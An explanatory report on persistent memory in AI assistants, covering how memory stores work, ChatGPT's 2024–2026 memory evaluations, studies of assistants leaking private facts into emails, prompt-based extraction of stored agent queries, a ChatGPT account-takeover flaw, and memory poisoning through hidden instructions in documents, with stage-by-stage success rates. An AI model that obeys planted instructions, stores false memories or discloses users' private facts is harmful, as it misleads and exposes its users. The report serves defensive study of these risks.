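# Persistent memory in AI assistants: risks, containment controls and governance

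## How does an AI assistant remember its user?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini now remember their users through persistent memory, which is information that an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. Someone who mentions in March that she is vegetarian can ask for dinner ideas in June and get meatless recipes without mentioning her diet again. This also means that a company's systems store a description of her, which continues to affect the assistant's answers long after she has forgotten what she told it.

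The language model at the core of an assistant does not store memories of its users. It takes in text and produces more text, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. These weights are the same for every user, and conversations do not change them. For the assistant to use on Tuesday what a user said on Monday, software around the model has to save some text on Monday and give it to the model again on Tuesday. The software keeps this text outside the weights in a memory store, which may be a database, a file or a written profile.

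Memory is different from the context window, the text a model can take in at one time, though people often confuse the two. The window holds instructions from the provider (the company that runs the assistant), the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached. Within a chat, the assistant can refer back to the opening message because that message is still in the window. A new chat begins without the earlier conversation or documents, apart from whatever the software fetches from the memory store.

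Pasting every old conversation into the context window might work for someone with a week of chats. But OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 post that announced ChatGPT's current memory system, describes designing for hundreds of millions of users and for histories that span several years. At that scale, each extra conversation in the window takes computing power, and most have no bearing on the user's question. A memory system therefore has to select from past conversations or condense them, and many problems with memory arise at this step.

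Training changes the model's weights, and therefore the model everyone uses, whereas saving the note "the user is vegetarian" changes no weights. The same text can still be both saved as a memory and used for training. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, according to its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. By default, it does not train on content from business, education or healthcare workspaces. The training setting is separate from the memory settings, so switching off one does not switch off the other.

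### The cycle: write, store, retrieve, use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of attacks on assistants' memory, put the whole process into two short equations. The first describes writing:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

A memory update can be written as M′ = M ∪ W(U, M). U is everything the assistant receives in one session. It has two parts, U = (q, d), where q is the user's request and d is any material the user attaches or links to, such as a PDF or a web page. M is the memory store before the session. W, the writer, is whatever mechanism selects what to keep. It uses both the new input and the existing store to produce a set of new memories, which may be empty. The union sign, ∪, means that these are added to the old memories, and M′ is the resulting store.

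The second equation describes a later session:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Here U′ is the new input, and R is retrieval, which selects the items in the store that seem relevant to U′. G is generation, in which the language model produces the answer y using only U′ and the items R selected. Even an alarming memory therefore has no effect on the answer unless R selects it, while a trivial one can distort the answer if it is retrieved at the wrong moment.

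Many assistants retrieve memories by similarity of meaning, as Pulipaka and colleagues note. A separate small model turns each memory into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same with the user's question. Texts on related subjects get lists that point in similar directions. The software compares two lists by taking the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a value near 0 means they are largely unrelated. The memories with the highest values go into the context window. The wording of a memory, as well as its content, therefore affects how often it is retrieved.

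A harmless fact illustrates the cycle. In May a user types "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", which is OpenAI's example. There is no attachment, so d is empty. W produces a line such as "The user is travelling to Singapore in July", which is added to the store. Two weeks later the same user opens a new chat and asks what shoes to bring on a work trip. The question does not mention Singapore, but R selects the stored line because it is about travel. The software places the line in the window beside the question, and G produces a recommendation for light shoes that can survive a downpour, without the user having to repeat the destination.

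After the summer, the user is back home in California and asks for take-out that is still open. R selects the old note again, and G recommends restaurants in Singapore. OpenAI illustrates stale memory with almost exactly this failure, in which the assistant says it is about 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests 24-hour prata shops to a person who lives near Portola Valley. The note was true when W wrote it, the store preserved it accurately, and R found it, but it became out of date when the user went home.

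This shows a limit of the first equation, in which the store can only grow. A system that corrects itself must also replace old entries, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI's current system does this automatically. The equation is still useful for showing where memories come from. The term d, the attached material, deserves the most attention because the writer uses it as well as the user's words. A memory "about the user" can therefore originate in a text that the user did not write and perhaps did not read.

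That opening matters because of prompt injection, in which an assistant follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or document, as if its user had given them. A language model receives the request and the document together as text and cannot reliably tell which sentences have the user's authority. A recipe page might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading it to recommend a certain brand of oil. The effect of such an instruction normally ends with the conversation if the assistant has no memory, but if it does, the hidden text can include an instruction to store something.

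### Four ways to build it

Assistants differ most in what W is and when it runs. In ChatGPT's original memory design, the language model does the writing during the conversation through a tool call, a structured piece of output that the surrounding software recognises and carries out. In this case, the software adds an item to a list. Each item is called a saved memory and stores one thing about the user, either on request or by the assistant's own choice. Because each write is a distinct event, the software can announce it immediately. The user can also read the list later in the settings.

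In memory synthesis, a background process reviews many past conversations to build and update a profile of the user. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming". No particular message triggers an update, and the user doesn't choose when it happens or see it happen. If the provider allows it, the user can see the resulting profile or a summary of it. The main attraction of this design is that, without being asked, it picks up facts that people mention in passing and would never think to dictate.

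A third approach uses separate software to save memories. Pulipaka and colleagues use the example of Mem0, a memory manager that developers can attach to an assistant. The language model replies to the user but writes no memories. The manager then reads the exchange and selects what to keep. Because this happens after the reply, the reply may not show that anything was saved. Whether users can view the stored memories depends on what the developer has built.

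An assistant can also keep its memory in ordinary text files, as OpenClaw does. OpenClaw is an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It writes to files in a working folder as it works and reads them back in later sessions. Anyone with access to the folder can open the files in a text editor, so in principle this is the easiest design to inspect, but in practice a user has to know that the folder exists and look in it. Any other program with permission to write in that folder can also alter the memory.

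Real products mix these designs. In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues classified ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as systems in which the model controls writing to memory through a memory tool or a built-in equivalent. A month later, OpenAI made background synthesis the foundation of ChatGPT's memory. To interpret measurements of how easily ChatGPT stores a false memory, readers therefore need to know which of the two designs the researchers tested.

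### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT's history shows how far the memory users can see has diverged from what the assistant actually remembers. OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024. The system relied on strong cues, especially explicit requests to remember something, and OpenAI now compares it to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The memories also went out of date. But the list of saved memories was the assistant's entire memory, so a user who had read all of it knew what the assistant could carry into the next chat.

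That ended on 10 April 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) describes the change as access to users' complete chat histories, which Google's Gemini had offered since mid-February. Plus and Pro subscribers got it first, except in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Free users followed in June 2025 with a lighter version that covered only recent chats. Outside Europe it turned on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled, while users in the European countries saw a prompt first. OpenAI has since explained that the April release used the first version of dreaming alongside the saved list. The harms examined in a later section came to light after that release.

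OpenAI says that first version was never good enough to stand alone. Its replacement arrived in June 2026, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* covered the release on 4 June. ChatGPT now writes a profile of the user in connected prose, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of keeping a list of separate facts, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reported. It updates the profile in the background without being asked. Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States received the feature first. OpenAI had also cut the computing power needed to serve free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them the feature too.

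The range of material that ChatGPT can draw on has also widened. According to OpenAI, it can include past chats, saved memories, files in the user's ChatGPT library, content from connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing guidance the user writes. The sources available depend on the user's plan and region. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw from chat history. ChatGPT searches that history only when past context seems likely to improve the answer. It may also use remembered details in web searches, for example by adding the user's city and diet to a search for restaurants.

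Users can see some of what ChatGPT remembers in two places. The memory summary is a page that describes what ChatGPT may use about them, and they can correct it there. Below some answers, a "Sources" panel lists items that contributed, such as an old chat or an email. Both are incomplete by design. OpenAI states that the summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, and that the panel may not show every factor behind a response. The 2026 summary is better written than the 2024 list, but a user who reads all of it learns less about what the assistant can draw on. A later section covers what corrections and deletions accomplish.

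Some users can still choose the older system. *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr), reports that ChatGPT sorts the saved list automatically, keeping items that are recent or often discussed in the foreground and moving the rest to the background, where they appear in grey. Users can also raise or lower an item's priority by hand. Few other controls in ChatGPT let users adjust retrieval without changing what is stored.

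Other large assistants combine the same methods to different degrees. Claude and Gemini both have a memory interface through which the model itself can write, and Gemini began using past chats about two months before ChatGPT did. All of these products work by saving text and showing it to a model again, so none depends on a model with a special ability to remember.

### How well does it work?

OpenAI evaluates memory against three aims. First, the assistant should carry useful context forward, so that a user has to tell it something only once. Testers give the model a prompt that it can answer well only by recalling a fact about the user, and count a success when the answer uses that fact correctly. Second, the assistant should follow the user's preferences and constraints. Testers might ask for meal ideas for a vegetarian user and check that the dishes are vegetarian. Third, its memory should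 stay current. For example, a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday is wrong once that Saturday has passed. Testers check this with prompts where the right answer depends on how much time has gone by.

The company compared three generations of the system, using the versions available to Plus and Pro subscribers. 爱范儿 reported all nine success rates, and The Decoder reported the same figures for seven of them.

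| Aim | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: current dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying context forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The bottom row changed most. The 2024 system relied on fixed notes that did not update as time passed, so it failed more than nine times in ten when the date mattered. Most of the improvement came with the first background process in 2025. The system still gets about a quarter of the time-dependent prompts wrong and misses the user's preference in more than a quarter of the tests for it. With hundreds of millions of users, many people still get outdated advice, such as suggestions for a trip they have already taken.

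OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, but the choice of prompts is a bigger limitation. OpenAI describes them as prompts where memory ought to help. A high score therefore shows that the assistant uses a relevant memory when one exists, but not how often it brings up an irrelevant one, such as a user's divorce in a chat about tax software. The closest OpenAI comes to addressing this is wanting the assistant to respect instructions like "don't bring up Stan again", which cover only cases where the user has already noticed the problem and complained.

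### What users gain

Memory makes an assistant more useful, and every restriction on it gives up some of that benefit. In OpenAI's most convincing example, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the assistant produces a long checklist of cables, converters and housings and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it starts from the user's camera, housing and two models of flash, recommends a particular trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will give automatic metering on both flashes at once.

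That user could have typed the equipment list into the question in a sentence or two. The Singapore itinerary in the same post shows that memory can do more than save typing. The assistant draws on its user's taste for wildlife photography, need for strong air conditioning at night and preference for quiet dinners, and it builds the trip around a day at the wildlife parks with breaks from the heat. Hardly anyone asking about a city would think to list all of that. Memory is most useful when users don't realise which facts are relevant, because those are the facts they will forget to supply if they have turned memory off.

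Memory also helps with long projects, because the user can pick up where the last chat stopped without explaining the background again. It helps people with a firm constraint too, since forgetting to mention it even once spoils the answer. OpenAI chose its examples to present a product, but the Singapore plan also shows a risk. The assistant with memory ranks hawker centres, the city's famous open-air food halls, last of its five suggestions because it remembers that the user dislikes cramped seating when eating alone. That ranking is useful if the user still feels that way, but if the remark came from one bad lunch two years ago, the user may miss some of the best food in Singapore without knowing why.

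## What private information can memory expose, and to whom?

An assistant's memory may hold a user's diagnosis, salary and the state of their marriage alongside minor preferences, such as a dislike of cramped restaurants. A remembered preference can lead the assistant to leave out a good place for lunch, but the more sensitive details can do far more harm if they reach the wrong person.

An assistant's memory can expose private information in four ways. First, the assistant can mention a fact in the wrong setting. For example, a user who is sharing her screen with colleagues asks where the team should eat, and the assistant rules out sushi, saying that she is pregnant. Second, it can disclose a fact to someone else while acting for her, such as in an email to her landlord. Third, an attacker can trick the assistant into revealing what it has stored. Fourth, someone can get into her account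 and read everything there. A strong password doesn't prevent the first two, which involve no attacker, because the assistant misjudges what to mention while trying to help.

### What makes a disclosure wrong

A woman may keep her pregnancy private from most people, but her doctor needs to know about it. Much of the research on leaks of private information from assistants' memory therefore uses contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that people keep their privacy when information flows in ways that fit the setting in which they shared it. According to the summary in *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), whether a flow fits depends on who passes the information on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for one purpose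 only.

Suppose a user tells her assistant that she has started taking lithium for bipolar disorder and that it leaves her groggy until about ten. A week later, she asks it to write to her psychiatrist about side effects. That message should include the drug, the dose and the grogginess. The next day, she asks for an email to her manager proposing to move the 8:30 team meeting to 10:30. Her manager decides on her promotion, and she mentioned the drug in order to look after her health. The email should propose the new time and perhaps say that early mornings are difficult at the moment, but it doesn't need to mention lithium.

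A filter that gave the diagnosis a fixed label would either remove it from the letter to the psychiatrist, where it is needed, or let it through to the manager. A rule against telling employers would also fail, because her company's occupational health doctor may need the diagnosis if the user later applies for adjusted hours, and some people would happily tell their manager. The assistant has to decide whether to share the diagnosis based on the recipient, the purpose and what it knows of the user's wishes, often with only a one-line instruction.

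### When the assistant writes for its user

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this judgement, and several later studies have reused the test. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 recorded facts on health, money, housing, legal trouble, relationships and other topics, and paired each person with about 46 writing tasks, such as applying to a loan officer for a loan. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate to share for each task, in the role of three people: one who guards privacy closely, one who weighs costs and benefits, and one who is unconcerned. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed, which limits the test to fairly clear mistakes. An average task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold.

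Each model received all of a person's memories, in the format ChatGPT used in September 2025, followed by the task. It wrote the message five times. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked which facts each version stated in full.

| Model | Private facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
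| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The middle column counts a fact as leaked if the model revealed it even once, in any task where it didn't belong, across all five versions. This differs from the share of messages that leak, because small chances add up quickly over many messages. If a fact has probability p of appearing in any one message, and the messages are independent, the probability that it appears at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.2% and n at 200 (forty tasks written five times each), the result is about 33%.

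GPT-5's single-version results are more useful for an ordinary user, who sends one version of each message. After one task, the model had leaked 0.1% of the private facts to people who shouldn't have them; after forty, it had leaked 9.6%. Any given email was therefore very unlikely to reveal any given fact, but the leaks added up over many emails.

Some leaks were unrelated to the recipient's purpose. GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B wrote messages that disclosed a change in blood pressure medication to a university's financial aid office, a divorce case number to a human resources department, the state's suspension of the user's nursing licence to a landlord, and a withheld $3,500 bonus to an emergency room. More often, the models kept to the right subject but included too much detail. In messages to the financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial facts that the office needed and leaked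 14.3% of those it didn't.

Stricter privacy instructions reduced GPT-5's leaks only by making it say less, so it also left out facts that the recipient needed. GPT-4o topped the table for a similar reason, as it left out more than half of the necessary information.

The design could bias these rates. GPT-5 generated the labels and was also one of the models tested, which may have inflated its score. The models also received every memory at once, whereas an assistant that retrieves only some memories has fewer facts to leak.

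Newer studies have repeated the test, though on small open models. *It Takes Two* (2026) ran it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found that about 26% of private facts had leaked after 48 tasks. Training the model to judge context reduced this to below 5%. However, *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning models for helpfulness made them worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones.

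In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to 4,410 conversations between two assistants, each with its own user's memories. They measured the share of private facts leaked in a single conversation, which gives much lower numbers than a count over forty tasks. Llama 3.1 8B leaked 0.8% and Qwen3 4B Instruct leaked 4.7%. Leakage rose as much as threefold when conversations went from one turn to six. Models that reason at length before answering leaked slightly more than versions that don't, whereas Mireshghallah and colleagues found that reasoning reduced leaks in single messages. Whether reasoning helps may depend on the model and the kind of exchange.

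Sharma and colleagues also found that models that completed more of the task leaked more, and they consider this a structural feature of current systems. *CI-Work*, a test of workplace agents with violation rates from 15.8% to 50.9%, found a similar tendency. But Goel and Gurevych's results from June 2026 suggest that a model can be useful and still leak relatively little. They gave fifteen agents access to a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps, and set them 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague the office shopping list. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% of the tasks and leaked something in 13.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%. Grok 4.3 did so in 78.6%, slightly fewer than Claude, and leaked in 91.5%.

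Those rates are a poor guide to how often agents leak private information in daily life, because the researchers used an automated search to find tasks that lead models to overshare. The agents also read from apps rather than a memory store. But all the models were tested on the same tasks, so the gap between their rates reflects a real difference, and a company choosing an assistant to write its staff's emails has good reason to ask for such a comparison.

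### One store for a whole life

An assistant that helps with a person's health care, work and family life may put facts from all three into a single store. When a clinic's patient portal, a payroll system and a family group chat held those facts separately, the payroll system couldn't reveal a diagnosis because it had never received one. In a shared store, keeping the facts separate depends on the model's judgement each time it writes something. ChatGPT's access to connected apps such as Gmail extends the problem to information the user never typed into a chat.

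Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of useful facts in memory constant and gradually added facts that were inappropriate for the task. GPT-5's leaks rose steadily, but its messages became no more complete. *PersistBench* (2026), which checks whether models carry memories from one part of a user's life into an unrelated conversation, found a median failure rate of 53%. The pregnant user with the shared screen has reason to worry about this kind of failure.

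Combining facts can also reveal new ones. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another session, she mentions the code she used to book it. Later she comes across a public directory which explains that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. She has never told the assistant that she is going to counselling, but anyone with all three pieces of information can work that out, along with the place and date. When she asks for a packing list for her next appointment, the assistant may include all of these details.

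A check at the moment of saving can't catch a secret that emerges only across sessions, because each detail, such as a date, looks harmless on its own. To measure the risk, Yang and colleagues wrote 288 cases in which the whole history revealed a sensitive fact but no single session did. They ran the sessions through six memory systems, including Mem0, and had the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answer an ordinary request that didn't require the secret. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. Disclosures occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system.

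Disclosure depended as much on the links between records as on the records themselves. In 207 cases, the researchers replaced the names and identifiers that tied separate records to one person, but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with a system called A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT.

This is why a synthesised profile can reveal more than the remarks behind it. Someone reading a list of saved memories has to notice that three entries belong together, but a profile in connected prose may already have joined them. Joining them can also introduce errors. If the user booked the counselling for her sister, "attends counselling on Tuesdays" is false, and an employer who reads it has no way to tell. But condensing can also lose a clue. Yang and colleagues designed some cases so that a memory system could merge the clues as it wrote. In those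 cases, the six systems averaged 28% as many disclosures as the full conversations produced. None of the six was ChatGPT's, so how much its background synthesis reveals is still unknown.

### Extracting the store through questions

An attacker who can talk to an assistant may be able to get its memories by asking for them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang et al., 2025) tested this on two agents running on GPT-4o. One helps clinicians search electronic health records by writing code, and the other shops on a simulated website. Each agent had 200 past requests in memory and retrieved the three or four most similar to each new request as examples.

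Asking directly for the stored queries worked poorly with the shopping agent, which can search and click but has no step for reciting text. The researchers therefore used prompts with two parts. The first identified the stored queries, with wording such as "I lost previous example queries", and the second asked the agent to output them through an action it could take, such as typing them into the shop's search box. Each prompt could expose only the few records that the agent retrieved in response, so the researchers had GPT-4 write thirty variations.

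The thirty prompts extracted 50 of the 200 stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. More than 80% of the prompts obtained everything the agent had retrieved. When the prompts left out the part about the output format, they extracted only 6 requests from the shopping agent.

How much leaked depended heavily on how the agent searched its memory. The health agent compared requests by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. When the researchers had it compare meanings instead, using the shopping agent's embedding model, the same attack extracted 20 requests rather than 50. More also leaked when an agent retrieved more records at a time or had more records stored.

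These agents kept every user's requests in one store, so any user could try to extract another's. ChatGPT users don't share a memory with strangers, so this form of the attack would return only their own data. The study is more relevant to a hospital or company that builds one agent for all its staff. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of systems with several users, also found a risk in shared memory. Information reached someone without the right to see it in 36.5% of cases when the agents had a shared store as well as private ones, compared with 10.1% when they had only private memory.

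Separate memory stores don't prevent every leak. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack through an external tool that the assistant calls while it works. The tool gains lasting influence over the assistant's memory and uses it to extract other records across later sessions. The attack extracted up to 80% of records with no limit on how often the user triggered it, and 47% after only 20 uses. The victim only has to connect a malicious tool and otherwise use the assistant normally. The attack depends on planting something in memory, which the next section examines.

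### Reading everything from inside the account

Someone who gets into a user's account doesn't need to coax the assistant into revealing private information. In October 2026, a research team called Parameter Labs found a way to get into ChatGPT users' accounts with a link. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) gives the team's explanation of how it worked.

ChatGPT can display a small working web page inside a chat. Because the page may contain anyone's code, ChatGPT runs it in an isolated frame that can't read the rest of the site. ChatGPT can also draw interactive graphs, using a mathematics library called MathLive. Once a graph had loaded, MathLive listened for messages on the main page without checking who sent them. Code in the isolated frame could therefore send MathLive new page content, which MathLive would insert into the main ChatGPT page.

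ChatGPT's security rules still blocked code placed directly in the page, but they allowed scripts from YouTube. One YouTube address returned code that the attacker had put in the request, so the browser treated it as a YouTube script and ran it with all the signed-in user's permissions.

An attacker needed only to put a graph and a web page into a ChatGPT conversation, publish it with the normal sharing feature and send someone the link. In the most refined version, the victim just had to open the link. The code could then list the victim's conversations, read private ones, send their contents to an outside server and take actions in the account. Goyal demonstrated the theft on conversations, but a signed-in user can also open the memory summary, so code with the same access could presumably have fetched that too.

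According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the case, the researchers reported the flaw on 18 October, OpenAI confirmed it on 21 October, and the fix was complete on 26 October. The team used only its own test accounts. Its tests prove that the attack worked, but they don't show whether someone else had found it first. OpenAI paid a $5,000 reward, which the programmer Simon Willison, in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (2026), called "a bit cheap" for something so serious. Ofonagoro (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session*, had reported another such flaw in September.

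### Does memory add much to the risk of chat logs?

The Parameter Labs flaw supports a reasonable objection to worrying about memory at all. Providers commonly keep users' conversations anyway, and a memory is mostly a shorter version of them. A thief who has someone's full chats about a divorce therefore gains little from a note saying that the person is divorced.

Some measurements suggest that memory systems disclose no more private information than the original text does, and sometimes slightly less. Besides testing the six memory systems, Yang and colleagues gave the model every past conversation in full. It then disclosed the secret in 22.9% of cases, more than with any of the memory systems. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) had an assistant write messages to other people and counted how many inappropriate facts it revealed. The rate was 50.8% when the model had the raw information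 in front of it, 50.2% with Mem0 and 45.5% with Letta, another memory system.

But both comparisons assume that the model reads the old material. In an assistant without memory, old chats stay in the provider's database, and the model doesn't see them when it writes a new email. The right comparison for that user is a model with no history, which had rates of zero in Yang and colleagues' test and 1.2% in *HEAMS*. Nearly all of the risk that an assistant will reveal private information inappropriately, for example in a letter to a landlord, comes from giving it access to the past. The same is true of the risk that someone will extract the information with crafted prompts, since a model can't recite text that the software never retrieves.

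With a memory system, the model also revealed some secrets that it had not revealed when reading the complete conversation history. These made up 15 of the 40 disclosures with A-Mem, 13 of 32 with MemGPT, and only 1 of 17 with a system called LangMem. Some of this may be chance, as a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A short note of what matters about a person may also be easier to repeat than a detail buried in a long chat.

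The objection holds up best against an intruder in the account. A memory profile saves the intruder some reading, but an intruder with a language model can search years of chats in minutes. Memory adds to this risk mainly when it contains facts from email or files that never appeared in a chat, or when it outlasts a conversation the user has deleted, which a later section covers. Someone who mainly fears a stolen password therefore gains little from turning memory off while leaving years of chats in the account. But for someone who lets the assistant write to an employer, turning memory off removes most of the risk that a diagnosis will appear in an email about a meeting.

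## How can an outsider plant a false memory, and what follows?

An outsider can make an assistant store false or hostile information about its user, which researchers call memory poisoning. The assistant only has to read something the outsider wrote, so the outsider doesn't need a password.

Suppose a man asks his assistant to summarise a web page about running injuries. Hidden text on the page causes the assistant to save a note that he prefers one brand of joint supplement. The summary is accurate, and he never visits the page again. Three weeks later he starts a new chat about a sore knee, and the assistant recommends that brand.

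An ordinary prompt injection ends with the conversation, and a user who notices an odd answer can go back to the source page. A planted memory takes effect in later conversations, long after the user has left that page. A filter that scans documents in the new chat will find nothing wrong, because the user hasn't attached any. The note also looks like a preference the user once expressed, which the assistant is meant to follow. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) adds that software often places memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. This helps the attacker because models give more weight to those instructions than to text from a web page.

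### Three conditions for success

Pulipaka and colleagues set out three conditions that a poisoning attack has to meet. The assistant must write the false memory to its store. In a later conversation, the software must retrieve it. The model must then act on it, when it could have ignored it. If researchers measure each rate only among the cases that met the previous condition, the rates multiply:

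success rate = writing rate × retrieval rate × use rate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask their assistants about a hostile page, and 60% of the assistants store the false memory. That leaves 600 people with a poisoned store. In the next conversation on a related subject, the software retrieves the memory for half of them, or 300 people. The model acts on it in 40% of those cases, or for 120 people. The attack therefore succeeds against 12% of those exposed (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12), although someone quoting a single stage could truthfully report 60%, 50% or 40%.

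The 12% covers only one later conversation, and the other 480 people with a poisoned store remain at risk in the next. In this example, each related conversation has a 20% chance of going wrong (0.5 × 0.4). If the chances were independent, the attack would succeed at least once in ten such conversations for 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of the 600 people, which is roughly 535. Real conversations aren't independent, since a note that matches one question badly will probably match similar questions badly too. But the attacker needs to get the note written only once, and can then wait for a later conversation to retrieve it.

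### How often assistants store the false memory

Pulipaka and colleagues ran the fullest test of all three stages in May 2026. They built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, computer code, patents, emails and company earnings calls. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coca-Cola or a large credit card debt. In the other 200, it was about how an agent should carry out tasks, such as where to send finished files.

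Each assistant received a document and an ordinary question about it. The attacker controlled only the document and couldn't see the memory store, the system prompt or any later conversation. The researchers used one attack text and changed only the memory it was meant to plant. They had chosen that text using other models, so they hadn't tailored it to the six they tested.

They tested two of the memory designs from the first section, one in which the model writes memories and one in which a separate memory manager does. The table shows how often the false memory was stored.

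| Model | Personal fact, model writes | Agent task, model writes | Personal fact, separate manager | Agent task, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

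(For DeepSeek's first figure, the paper's appendix gives 82.2% instead.)

A separate manager lowered the attack's success rate for every model, because the attack then works only if the model repeats the planted information in its reply and the manager judges it worth keeping. Even so, four of the six models ended up with a false personal fact in at least three-quarters of cases.

These rates are for a well-chosen attack. In a side test of twenty wordings, GPT-5.4 stored the memory between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the wording. When the models did their own writing, a cruder attack from earlier work, which put the false memory in a fake user review, succeeded in under 5% of cases with the two GPT models and never with Claude. With Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek, it planted a false personal fact in 62% to 79% of cases. An attacker who knows little about the subject could therefore have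 succeeded with some assistants and not others.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's clear advantage came partly from the software around it. The researchers reconstructed each provider's setup, meaning its system prompt, its memory tool and the way it presents documents to the model, and then swapped the setups on 100 of the pairs. Claude stored 36% of the false memories in its own setup and 77% in ChatGPT's, while GPT-5.5 stored 97% in ChatGPT's setup and 3% in Claude's. Claude itself also contributed, since in ChatGPT's setup it stored 56% of the false memories about agent tasks, against 94% for GPT-5.5. Some of the reconstructions relied on leaked or inferred prompts, so the exact numbers may not hold for the real products. The size of the differences still suggests that a provider can greatly change its exposure without training a new model.

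Claude was also more likely to warn the user. When it stored no false personal fact, it openly refused or flagged the hidden instruction 41.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5, which otherwise nearly always answered the question as if nothing had happened. Without a warning, a user may not know to distrust the page and may open it again with a different assistant.

To check that the attack worked outside their own test software, the researchers tried 25 documents on each of four providers' live websites. The false memory appeared in 24 cases with ChatGPT, 24 with Claude, 22 with Kimi and 16 with Gemini. For each model, they chose documents that had already worked against it in the test software. The results therefore show that an attack that works in the test software usually works on the live site, but not that Claude was as easy to fool as ChatGPT.

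### What happens after the memory is stored

A planted memory is dangerous mainly when the conversation turns to its subject. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 400 of the false memories in new conversations, half on a related subject and half on an unrelated one. A separate model selected which memories to retrieve. It selected the false memory in 90% to 98% of related conversations. In unrelated conversations, the rate was 3% to 8% for personal facts and 13% to 18% for agent tasks.

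A simpler retrieval method did worse with agent tasks. It fetched the five memories closest in meaning to the request, from a store of 40 to 60, and returned the planted one at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated tasks. It always returns five memories, however weak the match, and requests for an agent to act tend to resemble one another.

The study's best-known figure, 60% to 89%, concerns the last stage, but Pulipaka and colleagues describe it inconsistently. In their introduction, it is the rate at which software retrieves planted memories. In the abstract they published with the ICML machine-learning conference, it applies to all successful injections. In the results tables, it is the share of related agent tasks in which the model acted on the false memory once the software had retrieved it. Claude had the lowest rate, at 60%, and Gemini the highest, at 89%. For personal facts in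 ordinary conversation, the same measure ranged from 42% for GPT-5.4 to 85% for DeepSeek.

Multiplying the success rates of the three stages gives the success rate for the whole attack. For personal facts and related conversations, GPT-5.4 stored 94.0% of the memories, the software retrieved 95.7% of the stored memories, and the model used 45.6% of the retrieved ones, giving an overall success rate of 41.0%. The researchers published this calculation for five of the six models.

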